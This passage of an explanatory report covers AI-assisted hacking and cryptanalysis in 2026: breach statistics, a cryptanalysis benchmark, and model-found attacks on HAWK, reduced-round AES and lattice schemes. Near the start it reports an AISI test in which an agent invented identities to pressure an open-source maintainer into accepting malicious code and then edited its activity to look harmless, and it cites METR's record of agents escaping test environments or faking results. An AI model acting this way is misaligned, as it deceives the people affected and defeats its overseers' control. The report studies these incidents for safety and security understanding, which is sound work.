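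None of the break-ins required a difficult exploit, because Claude could use basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. AISI's tests used undefended networks, so they did not show whether a real company would detect an attack by a model. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, although their weak passwords suggest that they were not especially well defended.

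AISI also had an incident that month, while testing seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer, who refused to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

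AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident. It had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

This case raises fears about both persuasion and hacking. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it used social pressure to try to finish a technical task. In the DeepMind study's terms, the agent showed a propensity to manipulate but no efficacy.

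People have used this method successfully, so one refusal doesn't show that it is harmless. In 2024, a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. That effort targeted a single project, but agents could approach hundreds at once and would need only one maintainer to give in.

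It is hard to say how often agents would behave this way. Apart from the single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the unauthorised actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, mistakes in the set-up also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved when they had the information they needed. AISI is still trying to establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

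### Breach counts

Some in the security industry call October 2026 "Black October". The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 companies that investigate breaches, sell technology or provide insurance. Most reported large increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. Sygnia, an Israeli company, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it did from January to June.

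| Company | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times as many as in October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025 |
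| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | No change on October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | No change on October 2025 |

ITPro's headline, *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*, presents the top of the 30% to 100% range as the typical result.

The figures can't be averaged, because the companies counted different things. A rise in calls may overstate the rise in breaches. If a victim calls four companies because the first three are full, one breach produces four calls. Some callers may have had no breach, since the PHP flaws gave millions of server owners reason to worry that month. Incident counts depend on the number of customers, so a company with 30% more customers than last year would expect about 30% more incidents even if attackers were no more active.

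#### What else could explain the increase

Attacks were already increasing before the strongest hacking models existed. IT-Online's *Ransomware, GenAI drive surge in cyberthreats* (2025) reports that the security company Check Point counted 801 publicly reported ransomware cases in October 2025, 48% more than in October 2024. In these cases, attackers lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Several of the increases in the Reuters survey are about the same size, so they could partly continue an existing trend.

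The size of the increase also depends heavily on what is counted. Check Point's ransomware count rose by 48% in a year, but its count of all attacks per organisation rose by only 5% over the same period. Attacks per organisation rose by 18% in North America and fell by 15% in Africa. Criminals can use AI against targets on any continent, so something else must account for much of that regional difference.

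A single month can be unusual by chance or because of one popular flaw. National Law Review's *Compromised Credentials Responsible for 50% of Ransomware Attacks* reports Beazley Security figures in which August 2025 accounted for 26% of the ransomware incidents in half a year. An even spread would be about 17% a month, so August was more than 50% above the average. Chance is a less likely explanation when many companies see an increase at once, but a flaw in widely used software could affect all their customers in the same month.

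Investigators also cannot easily tell whether AI played a part in a particular breach. Beazley found that attackers most often got in with a valid stolen password for a company's remote-access system. The victim's records look much the same whether a person or a model entered the password. Hundreds of actions within a few seconds suggest automation, but not necessarily AI, since hackers have used automated tools for decades.

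Officials have nevertheless blamed AI for individual attacks. ITPro reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used it against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. Spain reported its first hack by an AI agent in September. These statements may well be correct, but "used AI" can mean anything from using it for an email to letting it run the whole intrusion. The Business Times also mentions the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, without explaining what part AI played.

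Rapid7's results are more informative. Its total rose by 41%, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at the company, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Minor intrusions would increase if AI mainly made simple attacks easier, as Anthropic's misuse cases suggest it does. But cheaper stolen passwords or better conventional tools could have the same effect.

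ITPro, citing the telecoms company Verizon, reports that the exploitation of software flaws rose 34% last year. Models that find flaws and write exploits would increase this figure, but so would slow patching.

AI probably contributed to the increase in October, since several groups were already using it to attack many victims at once, but the survey can't show how much. To estimate that, investigators would need to record how each attacker got in, how fast they moved and whether they left signs of using an AI model, then compare those records over several years.

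### Attacks that nobody counts

Breach counts are incomplete because victims don't notice every break-in. Two companies learned that test agents had broken into their systems only when Anthropic told them. Criminals can also get in unnoticed, and they won't tell the victim unless they can make money by doing so. Developers can find some of these attacks by searching their own records, but not attacks by people who run open models themselves.

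Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. It has reasons to play down misuse of its product and also to advertise the product's capabilities, and outsiders can't tell which affects its reports more. Its published hacking cases don't involve Mythos or Fable, which could mean that the safeguards on those models work or that Anthropic failed to detect some misuse.

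Incidents with test agents raise the same problem, because the organisation that made the mistake usually investigates it. The Hugging Face breach is a partial exception, since METR and Redwood Research reviewed it. Anthropic and AISI have said they intend to work with METR on outside reviews of their incidents. AISI turned down interview requests from Scientific American.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data.

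Most of this evidence leaves out failed attacks. Anthropic mentions some, including a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success. But nobody knows how many people tried to hack something with AI, failed and gave up.

The evidence also lacks a comparison with attacks that would have happened without AI. If criminals using AI break into 100 companies in a year, AI is responsible for 10 of those break-ins if the same criminals would have managed 90 without it, but for 80 if they would have managed only 20. In either case, the breach count would be 100 and developers could publish the same case studies.

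## Attacks on individual ciphers: a benchmark, HAWK and weakened AES

The attackers and test agents described so far got in through stolen passwords, faulty software and insecure settings, and none of them broke a cipher. But in 2026, language models began to find weaknesses in the mathematical design of ciphers and signature schemes. The designs they broke were mostly rejected candidates, new proposals or deliberately weakened versions of ciphers in use.

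### Neural networks before chatbots

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a neural network to attack Speck, a cipher that the NSA designed for cheap devices. He took pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way and encrypted them with a shortened version of Speck. The network learned to tell the results from random data. Against a perfect cipher, it would be right only half the time. If it does better, an attacker can guess the part of the key used in the last step, undo that step, and use the network to check whether the result looks less random, which suggests that the guess is right.

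The smallest version of Speck repeats its scrambling steps for 22 rounds, and Gohr's attack covered 11 of them. Each further round hides more of the pattern. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attack at 14 rounds, and even that needs too much computation to run.

Researchers at Meta and elsewhere began a similar project, SALSA, in 2022. They trained networks on a lattice problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker must find secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. ML-KEM's security depends on a version of this problem. But the first SALSA attacks worked in at most 128 dimensions and on secrets that were almost all zeros, while ML-KEM uses at least 512 dimensions and mostly non-zero secrets. Like Gohr's work, SALSA showed that a network could learn something about a cipher, but did not threaten any cipher in use.

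### A benchmark for cryptanalysis

Gohr and the SALSA team each built a network for one kind of problem. CryptanalysisBench, released in July 2026, tests whether general-purpose language models can read an unfamiliar design and break it. Of its 191 schemes, 183 come from four competitions in which NIST asked cryptographers to propose new standards and attack each other's proposals. Nearly all of these are losing entries. They include ciphers, signature schemes, key-agreement methods, and hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint.

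The model works in an isolated environment with the scheme's source code and documentation. A separate program, the challenger, holds the secret key and answers only requests the rules allow, such as encrypting a message the model chooses. The model can't read the challenger's memory, so it has to find a weakness in the scheme or in the code that implements it. It then submits an attack script, which must run without help and succeed against newly generated keys.

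In some tasks, the script only has to work out which of two messages the challenger encrypted, so guessing would be right half the time. The testers run each of these scripts 20 times and require at least 17 correct answers. Guessing would reach that score in about one in 800 sets of 20 runs.

Cryptographers already know practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The other 142 have no published practical attack, except for a few whose known attacks are too slow for the test. Fluri and colleagues also made three weakened versions of each of these 142 schemes, because the full version may be impossible to break. Models had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt.

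| Model | Schemes with known breaks (of 49) | Other schemes broken in at least one version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |

About 78% of each model's successes in the middle column exploited the scheme's design. The rest used bugs in the code its designers submitted.

In most failures, the models had found the weakness but ran out of time to write a working attack. When Mythos 5 had 16 hours instead of two, its score on the known breaks rose from 42 to 47. With the extra time it broke SIKE, a key-agreement scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition before researchers broke it. Mythos 5 needed almost nine hours to carry out the published attack.

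Models have improved quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 schemes, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Opus 4.6 broke 30. Three of the benchmark's eight authors work for Anthropic, which makes most of the tested models, but the automatic checking leaves little room for favouritism in the scores.

#### SpoC and KINDI

Together, the five models broke 14 of the 142 harder schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks came from programming mistakes, and two from gaps in the specification that allowed insecure code. The other two came from design flaws in SpoC and KINDI that Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported before.

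SpoC is a shared-key cipher that also detects tampering. It scrambles an internal state that includes the key, and anyone who sees the whole scrambled state can reverse the scrambling. One version of SpoC skips the first scramble when both the message and its attached data are empty. An attacker who gets the encryptions of an empty message and a one-block message can combine them to work out the whole state after a single scramble, then reverse that scramble to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack independently.

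KINDI is a method for two parties to agree on a shared key. An attacker can learn about the recipient's secret key in such a scheme by sending slightly altered messages and observing how the recipient's software reacts. The usual defence is to re-encrypt the decrypted message and check that the result matches what arrived. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time and published a proof that the scheme was safe without it. The proof relied on the claim that only one encrypted message could produce any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that small changes to the encrypted message could leave the shared key unchanged, and used this to recover the secret key.

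Neither scheme became a NIST standard, so these flaws put nobody's data at risk. But they show that models can find design flaws that human reviewers missed, including one that a published proof seemed to rule out. The models made much less progress on the strongest designs. In the hardest of the weakened versions, only Mythos 5 broke more than one or two schemes by real cryptanalysis.

#### Remembered attacks

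Contamination is a problem here too, because nearly all the known breaks are in published papers. The testers forbade the models to search for attacks and found no sign that they had searched, but a model could still reproduce an attack from its training data. While working on one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed and that it had to work from first principles. A model following such an instruction may present a memorized attack as its own reasoning.

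To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on its central component was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. It applies when someone uses the same secret with several public values. The attack takes longer with fewer values, from less than a minute with 127 to about an hour with 15 and about 33 hours with 11.

Four of the six models in this test recovered the secret with at least one of the larger allowances, and two of them needed only 25 values. They used simpler algebra than the published attack, including a trick not used in that attack. No model succeeded with 15 or 11 values, and none rediscovered the published method. The failure with 11 values is not very informative, since even the published method would need far longer than two hours. Still, the results suggest that the models can derive a moderately difficult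 attack themselves but cannot yet match the best new work by specialists.

### HAWK

The best evidence that a model can do more than this comes from HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), HAWK was one of nine schemes still under consideration in May 2026. It was the only one based on lattices.

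HAWK hides a very simple grid, like the points where the lines cross on a sheet of graph paper. Two arrows can describe the whole grid if adding and subtracting copies of them can reach every point. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) do this, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). In a toy version of HAWK, the owner keeps the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1) secret. The public key contains their squared lengths, which are 5 and 2, and a number that fixes the angle between them, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

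To forge signatures, an attacker has to find any two arrows on the grid that match the numbers 5, 2 and 3. This takes seconds on graph paper. In HAWK-512, the smaller of the two full versions, the grid has 1,024 dimensions, and the search is extremely hard.

#### The unused symmetry

A symmetry of a grid is a movement that leaves it looking the same, such as turning graph paper by 90 degrees. HAWK's grid has many symmetries, but an attacker who sees only the public key doesn't know most of them. In a 2025 paper, *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, van Gent and Pulles proved that knowing just one symmetry beyond the obvious ones would at least halve the scheme's security in bits, but they did not show how to find one.

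Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way. HAWK's arithmetic uses powers of a special complex number, and changing the sign of that number leaves the rules of the arithmetic intact. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had relied on a different symmetry of the arithmetic. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain how the change of sign leads to an attack:

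1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a second lattice, with half as many dimensions as the original.
2. They search this lattice for its shortest vectors, two of which reveal a useful symmetry of the hidden grid.
3. They use the symmetry to find a smaller lattice inside the original one, and its shortest vectors give them a working key.

Almost all the computation goes into searching for shortest vectors. A common estimate of the computation needed for one search is 2^(0.292n), where n is the number of dimensions searched, so halving n halves the exponent. The table shows Straznickas and Weis's estimates for a single search.

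| Version | Dimensions, old attack | Dimensions, new attack | Steps, old attack | Steps, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2⁶² | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹³² | 2⁷⁵ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁷⁴ | 2¹⁵⁰ |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a challenge, not for use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the expected work to break it at 2⁶⁴ before the discovery and 2³⁸ after it, a reduction by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The paper's estimates for one search imply a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The attack on this version is practical. Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys in a few hours each on one server.

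The break of the full versions is theoretical. A complete attack needs many searches, and the estimated number of elementary operations fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would still need about 10 million years to break HAWK-512.

The attack made HAWK unattractive. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main advantages were its small keys and fast signing. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, and Anthropic says it doesn't affect other lattice schemes.

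#### Seventeen hours

Anthropic announced the attack on 28 July 2026. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result held up, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), a paper on the problems behind other lattice schemes, dates the withdrawal to 29 July.

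Anthropic had shared the attack with the designers in June, so they had more than 17 hours to check it. Two months is still very fast for a scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review.

### Seven rounds of AES

Mythos Preview's other main result was an attack on a weakened form of AES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each 16-byte block of data in ten rounds. The best attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key, so cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin.

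Each additional round makes an attack much harder. Fluri and colleagues put the best known attacks at about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. An attack on seven of the ten rounds is therefore far less than 70% of the way to breaking AES.

#### How the attack works

Mythos Preview improved a meet-in-the-middle attack from 2013, which treats the four middle rounds separately from the outer ones. The attacker first builds a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce from a set of 256 related messages, then obtains encryptions of such messages under the unknown key. They guess the parts of the key needed to undo the outer rounds, work out what pattern the middle rounds would have produced if the guess were right, and reject the guess if that pattern isn't in the table.

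The 2013 attack had to guess nine bytes of the key in this way. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing one fewer byte divides the number of guesses by 256. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, describes how the model eliminated one byte with a method it named the Möbius Bridge.

The method works because the unknown byte changes the pattern in a regular way. Suppose, in ordinary arithmetic, that an unknown number s turns every entry v in a list into s² × v + s. If s is 3, the list 3, 7, 12 becomes 30, 66, 111. The gaps between entries grow from 4 and 5 to 36 and 45, but their ratio is still 4 to 5, as it would be for any other nonzero s. Someone who stores the ratios instead of the lists can recognise a match without guessing s. AES uses a different kind of arithmetic and the real fingerprint is more complicated, but the principle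 is the same.

Calculating the fingerprint takes so much computation that it would have cancelled the entire speedup in a simple version of the method. After further improvements, the estimated work fell from 6 × 10²⁹ encryptions (2⁹⁹) to between 8 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷. That makes the new attack about 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts the steps.

#### Why it is not a practical break

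The attacker also needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted under the same key. At 16 bytes each, that is about 6 × 10³² bytes, enough to fill around 30 billion billion 20-terabyte hard disks. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just transmitting the data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

The new method doesn't reduce this requirement. The imaginary machine from the table of security levels, which tests a billion billion keys per second, would need about 1.3 million years to produce the encryptions for breaking this version of AES, which nobody uses. The new method would then cut the analysis from about 20,000 years to between 24 and 104 years, which hardly changes the total.

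Anthropic has also described later results that it had not yet published in full. The most striking is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on that many rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but this is a much larger advance than the one on AES, and outsiders will be able to check the claim by running the attack.

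### What the models did and what people did

Each of the two main results cost about $100,000 in computing, at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it and persuaded the first.

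Anthropic describes the AES discovery as almost entirely autonomous. In early runs, the model concluded that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, chose seven rounds as the target and later refused to let it switch to another cipher. It found the Möbius Bridge three days after the last of these messages and refined the attack over the next few days.

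The researcher's messages contained no cryptography, so the technical ideas seem to be the model's. But the model would have given up or chosen an easier target without someone to insist on a difficult one. People can supply that persistence much more easily than expertise, so the human contribution is less reassuring than it might seem.

The cost figures leave out failed projects. Anthropic calls these the strongest attacks it has found, but has not said how many other searches it paid for. Outsiders also can't examine the original record of the AES discovery, because Anthropic (2026) published only a rewritten account of the model's reasoning, which lists every action but summarises the programs and their results.

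#### Checking as the bottleneck

Anyone can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code on a HAWK-256 public key and seeing whether the key it recovers can sign messages. The full AES attack takes too much computation to check this way.

Nasr and Carlini therefore ran the complete attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On seven-round AES itself, they recovered all 50 keys they had planted, but had to skip the two steps that need too much computation to run at full scale. They also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm part of the argument. The model had found the attack in about a week, but the two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They are not cryptography specialists, so experts might have been faster. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* states that the work has not been peer reviewed.

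Matthew Green, the cryptographer quoted earlier, considered the HAWK result much more important than the AES one. HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, and the attack ended that chance. He regarded the AES result as a small step and was not sure the speed-up would survive if someone worked out every detail of the attack. He was also struck that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and that the model combined known tools more thoroughly than people had.

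Green warned that models produce convincing false results more readily than true ones, which makes human attention the scarce resource. Software maintainers have the same problem with reports of flaws, but a false claim about a cipher can take longer to reject. Lean can help, although an expert still has to confirm that it checked the right statement.

People also have to check who should get credit. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them attribute parts of the attack to earlier researchers, and they say attribution is harder when AI has done much of the work.

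### Finding flaws before adoption

Anthropic presents both attacks as cryptography working as it should. NIST publishes proposals years before anyone has to rely on them so that people will try to break them. Practical attacks have since broken 47 of the 183 competition entries in CryptanalysisBench. Replacing a losing candidate takes almost no effort compared with replacing a cipher built into phones, bank cards and cars, which can take many years.

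A model that finds flaws for $100,000 could make these competitions much more thorough. Few people have the skills to study a new lattice scheme, and they can't give every candidate enough time. With such a model, HAWK's designers might have found the symmetry themselves and changed the design before submitting it.

This argument depends on whoever finds a flaw disclosing it. A government that used a model to discover the weakness in HAWK could have kept it secret, waited for people to adopt the scheme and looked for ways to improve the attack. The argument is also weaker for ciphers already in use. Anthropic thinks many of these have had less scrutiny than they deserve, and a flaw in one would put its users at risk until they could replace it. A flaw in an encryption scheme could also expose messages that someone had recorded years before.

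Green expects shared-key ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes, because designers of shared-key ciphers can combine many messy scrambling steps that leave attackers little structure to exploit. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure, and HAWK's hidden symmetry came from structure of this kind. Against AES, the model at most sped up an attack that remains impossible to carry out.

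### What "AI cracks code" can mean

Headlines about AI cracking codes often concern ciphers that are much easier to break than modern ones. Fluri and colleagues note that several earlier tests of language models used toy ciphers such as the Vigenère cipher, which people learned to break in the 19th century.

The solution of a Napoleonic cipher in October 2026 is also weak evidence about modern encryption. Clerks in Napoleon's time encrypted messages by hand, often by replacing letters, syllables and common words with numbers from a list. Repeated numbers reveal the method, because some words and letters are much more common than others. A British officer, George Scovell, broke one of the French army's most elaborate ciphers with pen and paper during the Napoleonic Wars. Deciphering an old message may still take great patience and a good knowledge of the language and the events. A model can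 help with both, but AES does not leave patterns like these repeated numbers.

Tracing the NSA's curve seeds was a different kind of puzzle. In the late 1990s, the NSA supplied a set of elliptic curves that became standard and are still widely used. It generated them by running starting values, called seeds, through a hash function, but never explained where the seeds came from. Some cryptographers suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

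Tracing a seed means finding out how someone produced it, for example by guessing a phrase and checking whether it gives the right value. This could make the suspicion more or less plausible, but it would not help anyone recover a private key. That would require solving the elliptic-curve problem, and knowing where the seeds came from does not make it easier.

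## Attacks on the mathematics of public-key encryption: lattices and factoring

The factoring-based scheme RSA and the lattice schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA are already standards, unlike HAWK. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that post-quantum encryption protected more than 35% of non-bot web traffic through Cloudflare in 2025.

### Short arrows and hidden errors

A few arrows can describe a whole lattice, as with HAWK's hidden grid. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) uses the arrows (3, 2) and (1, 4) as an example. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −2), the shortest arrow in this lattice. The arrows (19, 26) and (23, 32) describe the same lattice but make the short arrow much harder to see. In two dimensions, repeated subtraction finds it in a few steps. In hundreds of dimensions, there are too many combinations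 to try, and every known method is impractically slow.

The other problem is learning with errors, which the SALSA researchers attacked with neural networks. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The public key contains these equations:

- 2x + 7y = 8
- 5x + 4y = 1
- 11x + 3y = 13

The true answers are 7, 1 and 14, so two of the equations are off by one. If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them with school algebra. But the usual way to eliminate an unknown is to add multiples of one equation to another, which also multiplies and adds the errors. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors soon obscure the answer. An attacker could solve the toy version by trying all 289 possible pairs, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns.

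The two problems are closely related. The true answers correspond to a point in a lattice, and the published answers correspond to a spot very near it. A good method for finding short arrows also helps an attacker find the lattice point, which reveals the secret.

#### What structure saves

A list of 512 equations in 512 unknowns contains 262,144 coefficients. Because ML-KEM uses structured lattices, it arranges them in blocks in which each row repeats the one above, shifted one place to the right. The number that falls off the end returns at the front with its sign changed. A block that starts with the row (3, 1, 4, 2) continues like this:

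- (−2, 3, 1, 4)
- (−4, −2, 3, 1)
- (−1, −4, −2, 3)

The first row of each block determines the rest. The smallest version of ML-KEM has four blocks of 256 rows each, so it needs only 1,024 coefficients. A computer can also multiply by such a block very quickly. FrodoKEM, which lacks this structure, has a public key of at least 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM.

Even with structure, lattice schemes have to send a lot of data. Patton and Schwabe calculate that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic-curve scheme. Websites make these exchanges constantly, so the designers had good reason to save space.

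The designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, wrote in their official security analysis that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). That was reassuring only as long as nobody found a better attack that used that structure.

### Anthropic's four papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of lattices and is "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods on some of the problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

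Asymptotic speed describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, but it can be a poor guide to the work at any particular size. For example, a hypothetical old method might need 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one 2^(10d²) steps, where d is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach n.

| Size (n) | Doublings (d) | Steps, old method | Steps, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
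| 16 | 4 | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| 256 | 8 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 12 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |

The new method overtakes the old one just before size 1,024 and is much better at 4,096. But if everyone uses keys of size 256, the old method is still the better choice for an attacker. The new method's growth is quasi-polynomial, which means it is slower than exponential growth but faster than any fixed power of n.

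Anthropic's algorithm has this kind of growth, and keys of the size people use fall on the side of the crossover where it is slower. At those sizes, the company wrote, the method is "still dramatically slower than the methods that already exist", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic also tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat to widely used schemes.

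#### What the reviewers found

On 16 November, Anthropic sent its results to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside cryptographers. The group published its assessment on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The estimate is rough, since the group used AI models to optimise the attack and calculate its cost, but it leaves an enormous margin for error. ML-KEM's smallest version aims to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

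The new algorithm gains its advantage as blocks get larger, but all versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of 256 rows. The stronger versions add more blocks rather than larger ones, which makes the attack much slower. CIRG advises people to choose the highest security level their application can support.

Cloudflare's researchers reached the same conclusion a day later. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that they said the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists. At real key sizes, it would take more resources than our galaxy contains, according to the summary of their analysis in Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*. Computer scientists call such a method a "galactic algorithm" when it is faster than others only on problems too large to arise in practice.

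Nobody can confirm this result by recovering real keys, as HAWK's attackers could. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet. The mathematics can still be checked without such a machine. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published a version of the main claims in Lean, the proof-checking program.

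#### Lattices without structure

The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, they show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links between problems can be reassuring, because if any method of breaking a scheme would also solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades, that failure is evidence that the scheme is secure.

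Anthropic also reported that it found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and no better attack on mainstream structured schemes using ordinary computers. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the main unstructured schemes would survive quantum computers. A failed search is stronger evidence if it was thorough, so the group also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which schemes withstood attack and how much effort each attempt took.

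#### How much the result matters

Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency company Helius, marvelled at "how much of a nothingburger this was". For anyone choosing an encryption scheme this year, he is right. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point called the result "a genuine scientific milestone", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. That is also reasonable, because the structure thought to be harmless can help an attacker, at least in theory.

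CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at real key sizes. Cutting that computation by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ would be a major mathematical advance, yet the attack would still be useless against ML-KEM. However, a new idea could remove most of the computation at once. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available.

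Some other uses of structured lattices may be at greater risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for alternatives to the lattice methods that let a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. These methods often use a single block with thousands of rows. The new algorithm becomes relatively more effective as blocks grow, but that doesn't mean it breaks these methods.

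CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics. If a phone and a website mix an ML-KEM key with an elliptic-curve key, an eavesdropper has to break both.

### Factoring with ordinary computers

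The fastest known way to factor a large RSA number on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. It builds on an old trick of finding two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, 8² (64) and 3² (9) both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. So 55 divides 8² − 3², which equals (8 − 3) × (8 + 3), or 5 × 11.

For larger numbers, such pairs are rare, but an attacker can build one by combining other squares. To factor 1,649, for example, an attacker can start with 41² and 43², which leave remainders of 32 and 200 when divided by 1,649. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 and dividing by 1,649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649. The other factor is 97.

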